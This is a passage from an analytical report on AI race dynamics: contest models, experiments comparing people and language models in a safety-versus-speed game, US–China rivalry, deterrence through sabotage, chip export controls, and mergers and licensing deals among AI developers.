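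Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% levels and a link between Unsafe choices and participants' attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand, but they found neither. Participants chose Unsafe significantly more often in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later. But at that level, two players who always choose Unsafe also earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

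An unplanned analysis by Fernández Domingos and Han found that players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind affects players' choices is weaker than the evidence that they copy a rival, although the paper's title puts falling behind first. The effect of falling behind is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice. The setback also affected only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. The more reliable lesson for an agreement to slow down is that one visible breach is likely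 to provoke another.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 players from each of seven language models with 340 people over the first five rounds of the same game.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Although people and models had similar averages, people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow band. When the prompt described a company's executive as risk-tolerant instead of risk-averse, models' Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to their choices.

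Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, but the payoffs changed with the number of players, so these races don't cleanly test whether more rivals make a race less safe.

They also tested whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not among the seven. It got the rules right 97% of the time, but the updated state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A more capable model might do much better. Even so, a forecaster who uses language models to simulate rival developers should first check that the models can keep track of the race, and then vary the prompt to see whether the result holds.

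### What an agreement must make visible

The models and the human experiment point to three things that the parties need to observe.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's speed changes before its capability does, so a rival that can see speed gets an earlier warning than one that can see only capability. The closest practical measure of speed is how much computing power a developer uses for research and training. But a developer with better methods could speed up without using more chips, so compute records reveal large training runs much more reliably than research breakthroughs.

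**Internal capabilities.** Tests of unreleased models would cover part of that gap, because they measure results instead of inputs. They would have to be frequent, since longer intervals between tests give a developer more time to build a hidden lead. The parties also need to agree on where the safety threshold lies. The theoretical model assumes they do, but developers could easily disagree, and each could then sincerely accuse the other of a breach.

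**Response time.** Suppose evaluators need three months to detect a breach, and a rival needs six more to move its chips and researchers back to frontier work. The developer that cheated then has a nine-month advantage. If pacing works only if the lag is at most a year, that leaves a margin of three months. Developers could respond faster by keeping paused teams and chips ready, but this would also make it easier for them to break the agreement.

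More information does not always reduce the danger. In the race Armstrong and colleagues studied, the danger was lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability. Each team chose its safety level only once, so it could use information to decide how much risk to take but not to respond when a rival broke an agreement. Seeing what rivals are doing helps an agreement when the parties can still change course in response.

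### A paid intermediary between labs

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an arrangement that does not need a government to force labs to join. An intermediary would match labs that could gain by sharing computing power, data or research results. It would charge them a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

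Kapelko builds on Tan's model, in which developers may deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Sharing resources makes that problem worse at first, because it brings deployment closer. Kapelko proposes a fee to fund safety research, meant to equal the expected damage from this acceleration, like a pollution tax. If the research makes AI safe quickly enough, the range of conditions in which developers race at a loss eventually disappears.

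Labs use the intermediary only if the fee is lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Kapelko expects large labs to meet both conditions by a wide margin but offers no estimates, and a severe catastrophe could easily push the fee above the gain. Suppose two labs are each worth 100 and grow by 10% a year, and a deal would add 20 to their joint value. If safety research has five years and improves at a rate of 0.2 a year, Kapelko's formula sets the fee at about 15% of the damage from a catastrophe. Once the damage exceeds about 136, the fee is higher than the gain and no deal takes place. This avoids the extra acceleration, but the research fund then receives no money when the danger is greatest.

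Labs that have met through the intermediary could also make their next deal privately to avoid the fee. The intermediary would exclude any lab it caught, so the lab would lose its future deals. With damage of 100 and one deal a year, that threat works if the weight a lab puts on the next year is above about 0.74. With damage of 130, the fee takes nearly all the gain, so future deals are worth little and the weight must be above about 0.96. The threat also fails if a lab expects to win the race soon and has no further use for deals.

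The proof that the dangerous range closes assumes that a steady flow of deals and research money improves safety at a constant rate, and that little of the funded work speeds up AI capabilities. If the share that does exceeds a critical level, no number of deals is enough for safety to catch up in time. Under Kapelko's stricter measure of accumulated safety, a very large volume of deals becomes counterproductive if any of the research advances capabilities. The intermediary would therefore need a reliable way to tell safety research from capability research before funding it. Kapelko acknowledges that no accepted test does this for interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside.

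Kapelko also considers whether full information about rivals could trigger a late sprint to deployment, and argues that a public research fund would not make that danger worse. But the arrangement would not prevent a sprint either, because it does not limit speed. A lab could pay every fee, take part in every deal and still race to the end. The arrangement could help pay for safety research alongside an agreement to slow down, but it could not replace one.

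## Applying the test to states

Some of the answers change when the contestants are governments. No court can compel a government to keep a treaty, and two governments cannot merge as companies do. A government that loses may fear for its survival as well as its investment. A government can also obstruct or attack a rival's project, which the law forbids companies to do.

### Building or obstructing

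A state can improve its odds by adding to its own resources or by reducing its rival's. Suppose the United States has 70 units of computing power, China has 25, and r is 1. If the United States adds a unit, its chance of winning rises by 0.27 percentage points. If it removes a unit from China instead, its chance rises by 0.78 points. China, by contrast, gains almost three times as much from building a unit as from destroying an American one. In the ratio form, the larger gain divided by the smaller is close to the ratio of the two sides' resources, whatever the value of r.

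Obstruction therefore makes more sense for the leader, and export controls are the obvious way to do it. A follower does better by building, unless destroying a unit costs it less than about 36% of what it pays to build one. A cyberattack on a data centre might well be that cheap.

### Which states would pool computing power

Suppose a group of third countries with 5 units between them joins the contest, and r is 2. The shares of 70, 25 and 5 are only illustrative, though they imply a concentration index of 5,550, close to the 5,539 measured for AI developers grouped by nationality. If China and the third countries pool their resources, their joint chance of winning rises from 11.7% to 15.5%. If the United States and the third countries pool theirs, it rises only from 88.7% to 90.0%. As in the contests with fixed resources, the theory predicts that the weaker contestants will ally against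 the strongest.

The prediction fits poorly because third countries do not fully control their computing power, much of which consists of chips subject to US export rules. If siding with China reduced their 5 units to 1, and they later fought China for the prize, their own chance of winning would fall from 0.45% to 0.02%. They would do better to stay on good terms with the US.

In an older model of the balance of power, by Niou and Ordeshook, third countries have more influence when the leading countries are close in resources. As Bloch explains, any group with at least half of all resources can defeat the rest, and a country is safe if some such group needs it to reach half. With shares of 48, 42 and 10, even the smallest country is safe, because it gives a majority to whichever larger country it joins. If the shares are 70, 25 and 5 instead, the largest country can defeat the other two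 without an ally.

Small countries could also pool resources with each other. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If five countries with one unit each pooled them against rivals with 70 and 25, their joint chance of winning at r = 2 would rise from 0.09% to 0.45%. Such a pool would hardly affect who wins, but it could help the countries run and adapt models.

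### Burden-sharing and broken promises

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained why large allies, such as the United States in NATO, pay more than their share of the cost. An alliance's defence protects even the members that spend little on it. A large country has more to protect, so it keeps spending after the small ones have stopped.

Distrust can reverse this pattern. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler study two allies that face an outsider and know that their alliance may collapse, leaving all three to fight each other. In one of their examples, the stronger ally has 46% of all resources, the weaker has 29% and the outsider has 25%. If the alliance is certain to hold, their formulas imply that the stronger ally commits 37% of its resources to the fight and the weaker only 1.4%. If the alliance has an even chance of collapsing, the stronger commits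 35% and the weaker 45%, because the weaker ally is also arming against its partner.

Distrust also makes the alliance more likely to win. With three equal states, its chance rises from 44% to 56% as the risk of collapse goes from zero to one half. By Niou and Zeigler's formulas, some distrust raises the allies' payoffs only slightly, though they describe the gain as considerable. If the three states' resources total 100, each ally's payoff rises from 12.3 to at most 12.5.

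They conclude that a state should generally join the stronger side if the potential ally is a friend, and the weaker side if it is an enemy. The advice about friends does not always follow from their formulas. With resources of 40, 35 and 25, a middle state that trusts both others completely still earns more by joining the weakest (14.3) than the strongest (12.1). In this model the victors seize the loser's resources, so they gain more from defeating a stronger opponent. This assumption fits a war better than a race to build AI.

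Estimates of how often allies keep their word depend on what counts as a promise. Bloch reports two rates: 27% from Sabrosky (1980), and about 75% from Leeds and colleagues (2000), who counted only the help that each treaty's exact terms required. The 75% rate is the better guide to whether states do what they have signed, but the 27% rate is a reason not to assume that an ally will join every war.

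Both figures may understate how reliable alliances are. In a model by Morrow that Bloch describes, an ally willing to fight can deter an attack, so wars would mostly test alliances that the attacker doubted. But these records are of promises to fight, and a promise to hold back a valuable technology could be harder to keep. If two states each had a 75% chance of keeping an AI treaty, independently of each other, both would keep it only 56% of the time. Precise terms would at least help the parties agree on what counts as a breach.

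### How each side values the other's win

Let w again be the value a state puts on its rival's win, as a fraction of the value it puts on its own. With two equal states, a prize of 100 and r = 1, each spends 25 if w is 0. If each considers its rival's win as bad as its own would be good, w is −1, and each spends 50 and expects a payoff of −50.

Some Americans appear to put w at zero or below. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian state could use AI to dominate the world permanently. China also has reasons to fear American domination, although the same paper concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Third countries may value an American victory and a Chinese one very differently, and a country that expects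 to share in a friendly power's success has little reason to contribute to it.

### The RAND game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper RAND published in June, models the United States and China as the players in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

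Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AI breakthroughs could make possible. Each makes the rivalry less stable. One possible reason repeated play does so, even though it lets rivals punish a breach, is that early gains carry over from one round to the next, so a state that has fallen behind is less able to punish. In the last version, the two sides also face growing risks from misuse, AI that does not do what people intend and the spread of dangerous systems. These shared risks could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

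Shared danger can change the game itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, summarise the view they oppose with these payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better in both columns. Suppose, though, that a state racing alone may lose control of its own AI, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Each state then does best by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and racing if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that such a game has two equilibria and that both players prefer the cooperative one.

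With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that its rival will too. If the danger also lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 67%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these percentages are illustrations. People who disagree about which game the two countries are playing largely disagree about how dangerous it would be to win.

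### Racing, cooperation and the threat of sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing also argue that it would bring AGI's benefits sooner and give safety researchers the advanced systems they need to study. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

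The main objection is that a race endangers the winner too. A hurried developer has less time for safety, and a rival that expects to be permanently dominated has a reason to start a preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. They accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but argue that a state can influence whether its opponent races.

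They therefore prefer cooperation, which they expect to deliver most of the benefits with much less risk. The difficulty is checking that the other side complies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* itself notes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, cannot easily be counted. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries.

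A third position relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduce Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that China would sabotage an American attempt to build superintelligence alone, and that the United States would back down, from the recommendation that both countries advance slowly together under that threat.

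Whether the threat of attack works depends partly on secrecy. Suppose a slow joint path is worth 40 to the leader and a successful dash for superintelligence is worth 100. If the rival discovers the dash, it attacks, and the dash is then worth only 20 on average. The leader holds back unless it thinks it has more than a 25% chance of hiding the project until it is too late for the rival to stop it.

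The rival must also be willing to attack. If losing would do it 100 units of harm and sabotage works half the time, an attack makes sense only if the expected harm from retaliation is below 50. Greater fear of losing makes the rival's threat more believable, but it also makes the leader less willing to stop. An essay from the Lowy Institute argues that deterrence fails once a state regards losing its sovereignty as worse than destruction.

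The most serious objection to MAIM is that nobody has defined when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for domination, so a nervous rival might attack too early. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. In the contest model, resilience raises w by making a rival's win less harmful, which weakens the motives for both racing and sabotage. A country can also start building resilience without anyone else's consent.

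### Chip controls and the weaker side's response

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips that will serve Chinese companies remotely from data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating used in US export rules. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that level. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts buyers with US headquarters. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions.

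In a contest, the rule is an attempt to widen a resource gap. If it cut China's computing power from 25 to 20, America's odds at r = 1 would rise from 2.8:1 to 3.5:1. If American companies also rented the freed capacity, the odds would be 3.75:1. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Asian data centres are already approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand.

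How the weaker side responds depends on what it thinks it would lose. If two states start out equal, with r = 1 and a prize of 100, and controls double the cost of effort for one of them, that state's effort falls from 25 to 11.1 and its chance of winning falls from a half to a third. But if the controls also convince it that its rival seeks domination, so that its w drops from 0 to −1, its effort returns to 25, and it spends 50 instead of 25 to sustain that effort.

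The weaker side also has more reason to seek substitutes, such as domestic chips and more efficient methods. Sabotage becomes more attractive too, because if each unit costs the weaker side twice as much to build, it can justify spending about twice as much to destroy one of its rival's units.

Early evidence shows both delay and substitution. The Business Times' sources say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, has postponed a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It instead released one with 750 billion and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. But the postponement began before the rule could have had much effect, and one source attributes it partly to American companies' safeguards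 against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers.

A wider gap could make the leader more careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is 0.5, doubling a lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety from 60% to 100%. If the controls also raise enmity to 1, safety stays at 60%. Washington would need to reassure China about how it would use a lead, because higher enmity could otherwise cancel the safety benefit.

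### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at the end of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Others will have to carry the proposal forward because he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

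Shared verification methods would give rivals what they most need to pace each other, as long as the methods cover unreleased systems. The call includes no penalty for a state that refuses to join or breaks the rules.

Most of the benefit of an agreement depends on the United States and China signing it. If only those two countries can win, their agreement is easier to keep than one among three equal rivals, because there is no third rival to exploit an alliance between the other two, and because cooperation between two rivals requires less patience than cooperation among three. Other countries could still help by hosting inspectors, reporting where large numbers of chips are, and refusing to shelter a project that breaks the agreement.

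## Comparing the predictions with mergers and acquisitions in the AI industry

By early December 2026, no two leading AI developers had merged. The industry has produced many other combinations, most of which either joined a developer to a supplier or customer, or moved a developer's staff and technology to a larger company that didn't buy the developer itself. The table lists well-known deals and attempted deals since 2023.

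| Date | Parties | Kind of deal | Price | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Minority stake with cloud contract | $10 billion (reported) | A share of future profits |
| Sept 2023 to Nov 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic | Minority stake with cloud contract | $8 billion | A minority stake |
| Nov 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Merger of rivals, declined | None reported | Nothing |
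| Mar 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | Licence and hiring | $650 million (reported) | A licence, the founders and most staff |
| June 2024 | Amazon, Adept | Licence and hiring | Not disclosed | A licence, the founders and part of the team |
| Aug 2024 | Google, Character.AI | Licence and hiring | $2.7 billion (reported) | A licence, the founders and some researchers |
| Mar 2025 | xAI, X | Purchase of a supplier and sales channel | $33 billion in shares | The whole company |
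| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | Minority stake and hiring | About $14.3 billion | 49% of the company, and its chief executive |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | Licence and hiring | $2.4 billion (reported) | A licence, the chief executive and some researchers |
| Dec 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | Licence and hiring | $17 billion or $20 billion (reports differ) | A licence, the founder and other executives |
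| Feb 2026 | SpaceX, xAI | Purchase by a supplier | $250 billion in shares | The whole company |
| Sept 2026 | Cohere, Aleph Alpha | Merger of smaller developers, awaiting approval | Combined value $20 billion (reported) | Both companies, once regulators approve |
| Oct to Dec 2026 | Tesla, SpaceX | Merger of business partners, abandoned | None agreed | Nothing |

### Who controls effort after each kind of deal

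In a merger of direct rivals, one owner takes over both research budgets. The only signed deal in the table that comes close is between Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cohere announced the agreement on 16 September 2026 and plans headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The two companies overlap only partly. Aleph Alpha had already turned from frontier models to software that fits AI into customers' systems, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

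When a supplier or customer buys a developer, the number of developers stays the same. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, also did not change who decided xAI's effort, because Elon Musk was already chief executive of both companies (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Reuters, 2026, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*), which gave them about a fifth of the combined company. According to Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, they also gained a way to sell their shares through SpaceX's planned stock market listing.

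Licensing deals are harder to classify. A large company pays for the right to use a start-up's technology and hires its founders and best researchers, but leaves the start-up in existence. Some people call these deals "reverse acquihires", according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. The buyer directs the people who moved, but the start-up keeps its name and remaining staff, and it can still sell the technology to others if the licence is non-exclusive.

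The two companies remain legally separate, but the start-up's effort may have fallen to almost nothing. With three equal developers and r = 1, removing one rival's effort this way is worth up to 13.9 to the buyer, as much as buying the whole company.

A minority investor leaves the developer in charge of its own effort but can influence the cost of that effort, because the same deal usually covers the computing power that the developer rents. Microsoft's and Amazon's stakes work this way. The investor also receives part of the prize if the developer wins. Google has a stake in Anthropic and its own frontier models, so if Anthropic wins, Google loses slightly less than a rival without a stake would.

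Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, combines two of these arrangements. Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI operations. If Meta had only bought the stake, Wang would have kept directing Scale's work, but hiring him moved his effort to Meta.

### Do weaker developers join against the leaders?

The theory with fixed resources predicts that the weaker contestants will combine against the strongest if r is above 1. The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha fits this prediction. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) describes it as an attempt to rival OpenAI and Anthropic.

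The companies' sizes make that explanation doubtful. Cohere's revenue was $240 million in 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). SpaceX's AI business took in about 32 times as much, $7.6 billion, in a single quarter of 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *‘The Fix Is In’ in AI*). Aleph Alpha adds very little to Cohere's resources, as 中财网 puts its 2023 revenue at less than €1 million. Even at r = 2, a partner that adds 1% to a developer's resources multiplies the developer's odds against a rival by only 1.02.

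The money that comes with the merger matters much more. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and already backs Aleph Alpha, plans to invest €500 million, more than twice Cohere's annual revenue. It will also supply computing power through its cloud business, and is building a data centre for 100,000 AI chips. Deutscher adds that a group of investors backed by the Canadian government might invest another $3 billion.

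Both companies sell to governments and businesses that want to run AI on their own infrastructure and under local law. An American leader with better models may still be at a disadvantage with these customers. This market looks like one of the refuges Hirshleifer had in mind. The merger is probably better evidence about the contest for these customers than about the contest to build the most capable AI.

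The more common pattern in the table is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leading staff of a much smaller developer, and the small developers did not join each other. In the fixed-resource model, a strong contestant gains little from a weak partner, but the model assumes that all contestants have the same kind of resources. In these deals, the large company had chips and cash, while the start-up had researchers. A start-up that cannot pay for its next training run is also no longer really an independent contestant.

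A leader may also want to keep a team away from a rival. OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, before Google hired Windsurf's chief executive. If Google expected a competitor to get the team, the hire was worth more to Google than the team's work alone. Nobody outside Google can say how much of the price reflected this.

Character.AI left the contest without merging with a rival. Google licensed its technology and hired its founders in 2024, and in 2026 the company went into bankruptcy and put its platform up for sale. The basic model also predicts that contestants whose costs are too high will drop out without a merger.

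### Are the partners complementary?

Nearly every deal in the table joins different inputs. SpaceX had launch capacity and access to capital, and xAI had models. Meta has computing power and users, and Scale AI has expertise in training data. This is consistent with the finding that combining is worthwhile when each partner has plenty of what the other lacks. But it is a weak test, because almost any two companies differ somehow, and both have an incentive to present the difference as a strength. The deals also don't show how much more the inputs produced together than apart, which determines whether complementarity is strong enough to make combining worthwhile.

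Nvidia's deal with Groq is the clearest exception. Both companies design chips for running AI models, so Groq's technology was partly a substitute for Nvidia's own. Nvidia may have gained from a better design, from having one fewer competitor, or from both. Two US senators suspected that Nvidia wanted to remove a competitor. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026) reports that they asked the company whether the deal illegally consolidated its power in the market for AI computing.

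### Do outsiders gain?

When two of three equal developers merge at r = 1, the outsider gains five times as much as the partners combined. The usual test of such a prediction is whether rivals' share prices rise on the day a deal is announced. Several of the most relevant rivals had no listed shares when these deals took place, so there is little to measure.

The closest competitor outside the Cohere deal is Mistral, a French developer that also sells to European companies and governments. 中财网 reports that Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion in September 2026, the week before Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed. This is in the predicted direction, because an outsider that expected weaker competition would be worth more. But investors had also raised their valuation of Cohere, from $7 billion a year earlier to a reported $20 billion for the merged company. A general rise in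 what investors will pay for AI companies would explain both.

The Tesla–SpaceX merger talks do provide evidence from share prices, but only about the partners, not outsiders. When the companies ended the talks on 7 December 2026, Tesla's shares fell 12% and SpaceX's stayed flat, according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger talks over valuation deadlock* (2026). Tesla had been worth $1.62 trillion, so its shareholders lost about $194 billion. Investors may have expected the merger to create value and nearly all of it to go to Tesla's shareholders, or the news may have made them doubt Tesla's prospects as a separate company.

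### How merger control has treated these deals

How merger law treats a deal depends on the deal's form, whereas its predicted effects in contest theory depend on who controls effort. This difference is clearest in licensing and hiring deals.

In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before large acquisitions. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stressed that this duty applies to purchases of "assets or stock". A company that only hires people and takes a non-exclusive licence can argue that it has bought neither. In January 2026, Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine whether such deals were meant to avoid its review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The next month, Senators Warren, Wyden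 and Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any such deals that break antitrust law.

The agencies can challenge an acquisition that harms competition even if no one notified them of it. The Justice Department opened an investigation into Nvidia and Groq soon after they announced their deal in December 2025. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the investigation was still under way in September 2026, and the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia defends the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers.

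Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been more willing to treat hiring as a merger. In September 2024, it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger it could review, but it cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. In March 2025, it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

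The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but never ruled on whether it harmed competition. The deal was too small to meet the EU's revenue thresholds, so the Commission depended on member states to refer it. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court limited such referrals in September 2024. The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Commission has since published a draft of new merger guidelines, the first overhaul in two decades.

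These outcomes give a large company good reason to license a start-up's technology rather than buy the start-up. The company quickly gets most of what it wants, with a lower risk that a regulator will stop the deal. A forecaster who counts only formal mergers will therefore miss much of the consolidation. The forecaster would get a better count by recording where the leading researchers and the computing power went, and whether the start-up kept training frontier models.

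### Why no two leading developers have merged

The one known attempt to merge rival AI developers came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about taking the job and possibly merging the companies, but he declined both, according to two people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023).

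Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, later gave a slightly different account, testifying in a lawsuit that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", The Information reported. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever blamed "practical obstacles" for the collapse of the talks; the institute suggests that these probably involved both companies' agreements with investors. Helen Toner, another former board member, disputed Sutskever's claim that she had suggested the merger. On either account, OpenAI's loss of its leader explains the talks better than a calculated response to competition does.

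Low gain is the explanation that follows most directly from the theory. At r = 1, if there are four or more equal developers, two of them lose by merging, and in 2026 at least four developers had models near the frontier. But the prediction is fragile, because with four developers and a single merged research programme, the two gain by merging once r exceeds 1.09, and nobody knows r that precisely.

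Merger law might deter such a deal, but no pair of leading developers has yet tested it. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would be a plain purchase of stock, not a deal structured as a licence, and both companies' lawyers would expect a long review. However, the law did not stop either of the largest failed attempts in the table. Anthropic refused before any regulator was involved, and Tesla and SpaceX could not agree on terms.

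The second case shows how hard it is to agree on a price even when one person has great influence over both companies. Musk holds more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX but only about a fifth of Tesla's stock. Each company therefore appointed a committee of independent directors to negotiate without him. Parekh explains that Tesla would also have needed the approval of a majority of all its shares, not just of those voted. SpaceX blamed the failure of the talks on "price and other terms" in a filing quoted in Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026).

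At the market values Reuters gives, $1.62 trillion for Tesla and $1.79 trillion for SpaceX, Tesla's shareholders would have received 47.5% of the merged company. Each percentage point of the merged company would have been worth about $34 billion. If Tesla's committee valued Tesla at $1.9 trillion and SpaceX's committee valued SpaceX at $2.0 trillion, a merger could satisfy both only if it made the merged company worth at least $3.9 trillion, 14% more than the two companies' combined market value. The contest model omits this problem because it assumes that everyone agrees on what each company would earn alone.

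Rivals racing to build advanced AI would probably disagree by more, since each may believe that it is about to pull ahead. They would also have to agree on who runs the merged company. Amodei left a senior job at OpenAI in 2020 over differences about how to run an AI start-up, and he turned down the 2023 approach even though it offered him the top position.

The last possible factor is access to capital, which seems to explain which developers sell. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, a month before SpaceX bought it, and SpaceX listed its shares in June. Parekh expected Anthropic and OpenAI to list theirs too. A developer that can raise such sums alone doesn't need a rival's money, and a rival would bring more of the inputs it already has. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were trying to fund frontier models with much less money when they made their deals.

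Capital and control together look like the best explanation. Leading developers have been able to fund their own efforts, so they have had little reason to accept a partner's valuation or leadership. Low gain from merging may also contribute, but the record doesn't distinguish mergers that would lose money from those that would be profitable if the owners could agree. The explanations would predict different outcomes if investors became unwilling to fund several frontier developers at once. Leaders should then merge if capital had kept them apart, but not if r is low and four or more of them remain.

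Tesla and SpaceX also show that partners can keep some of the benefits of a merger without merging. They are still building a chip plant, Terafab, together in Texas. In Dollinger's model, cooperating without merging is the better choice when the main gain is a lower cost of effort.

### What the record leaves out

Thirteen deals and attempts are too few to estimate anything, and three of them involve Musk's companies. Musk controlled both companies in two of those three, xAI's purchase of X and SpaceX's purchase of xAI, so they are poor evidence about how independent rivals behave. Most of the others had several motives, such as tax, staff retention, an upcoming stock market listing or a government's wish for a domestic supplier.

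A more serious gap is the mergers that companies considered and dropped, since private companies do not have to announce failed talks. The public learned of the approach to Anthropic from anonymous sources, and of Anthropic's reported enthusiasm only because a lawsuit forced a witness to testify. A list of completed deals cannot show what keeps leading developers from merging. If they often discuss merging and then give up over price, the obstacle is bargaining. If they never discuss it, they more likely see little gain or fear regulators.

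## Comparing the predictions with agreements between rival developers

The leading AI developers have not merged, but they have made promises and agreements about safety, covering information, testing and standards. By early December 2026, no known agreement limited how fast any of them develops AI, although several chief executives had publicly supported slowing down.

### The early promises

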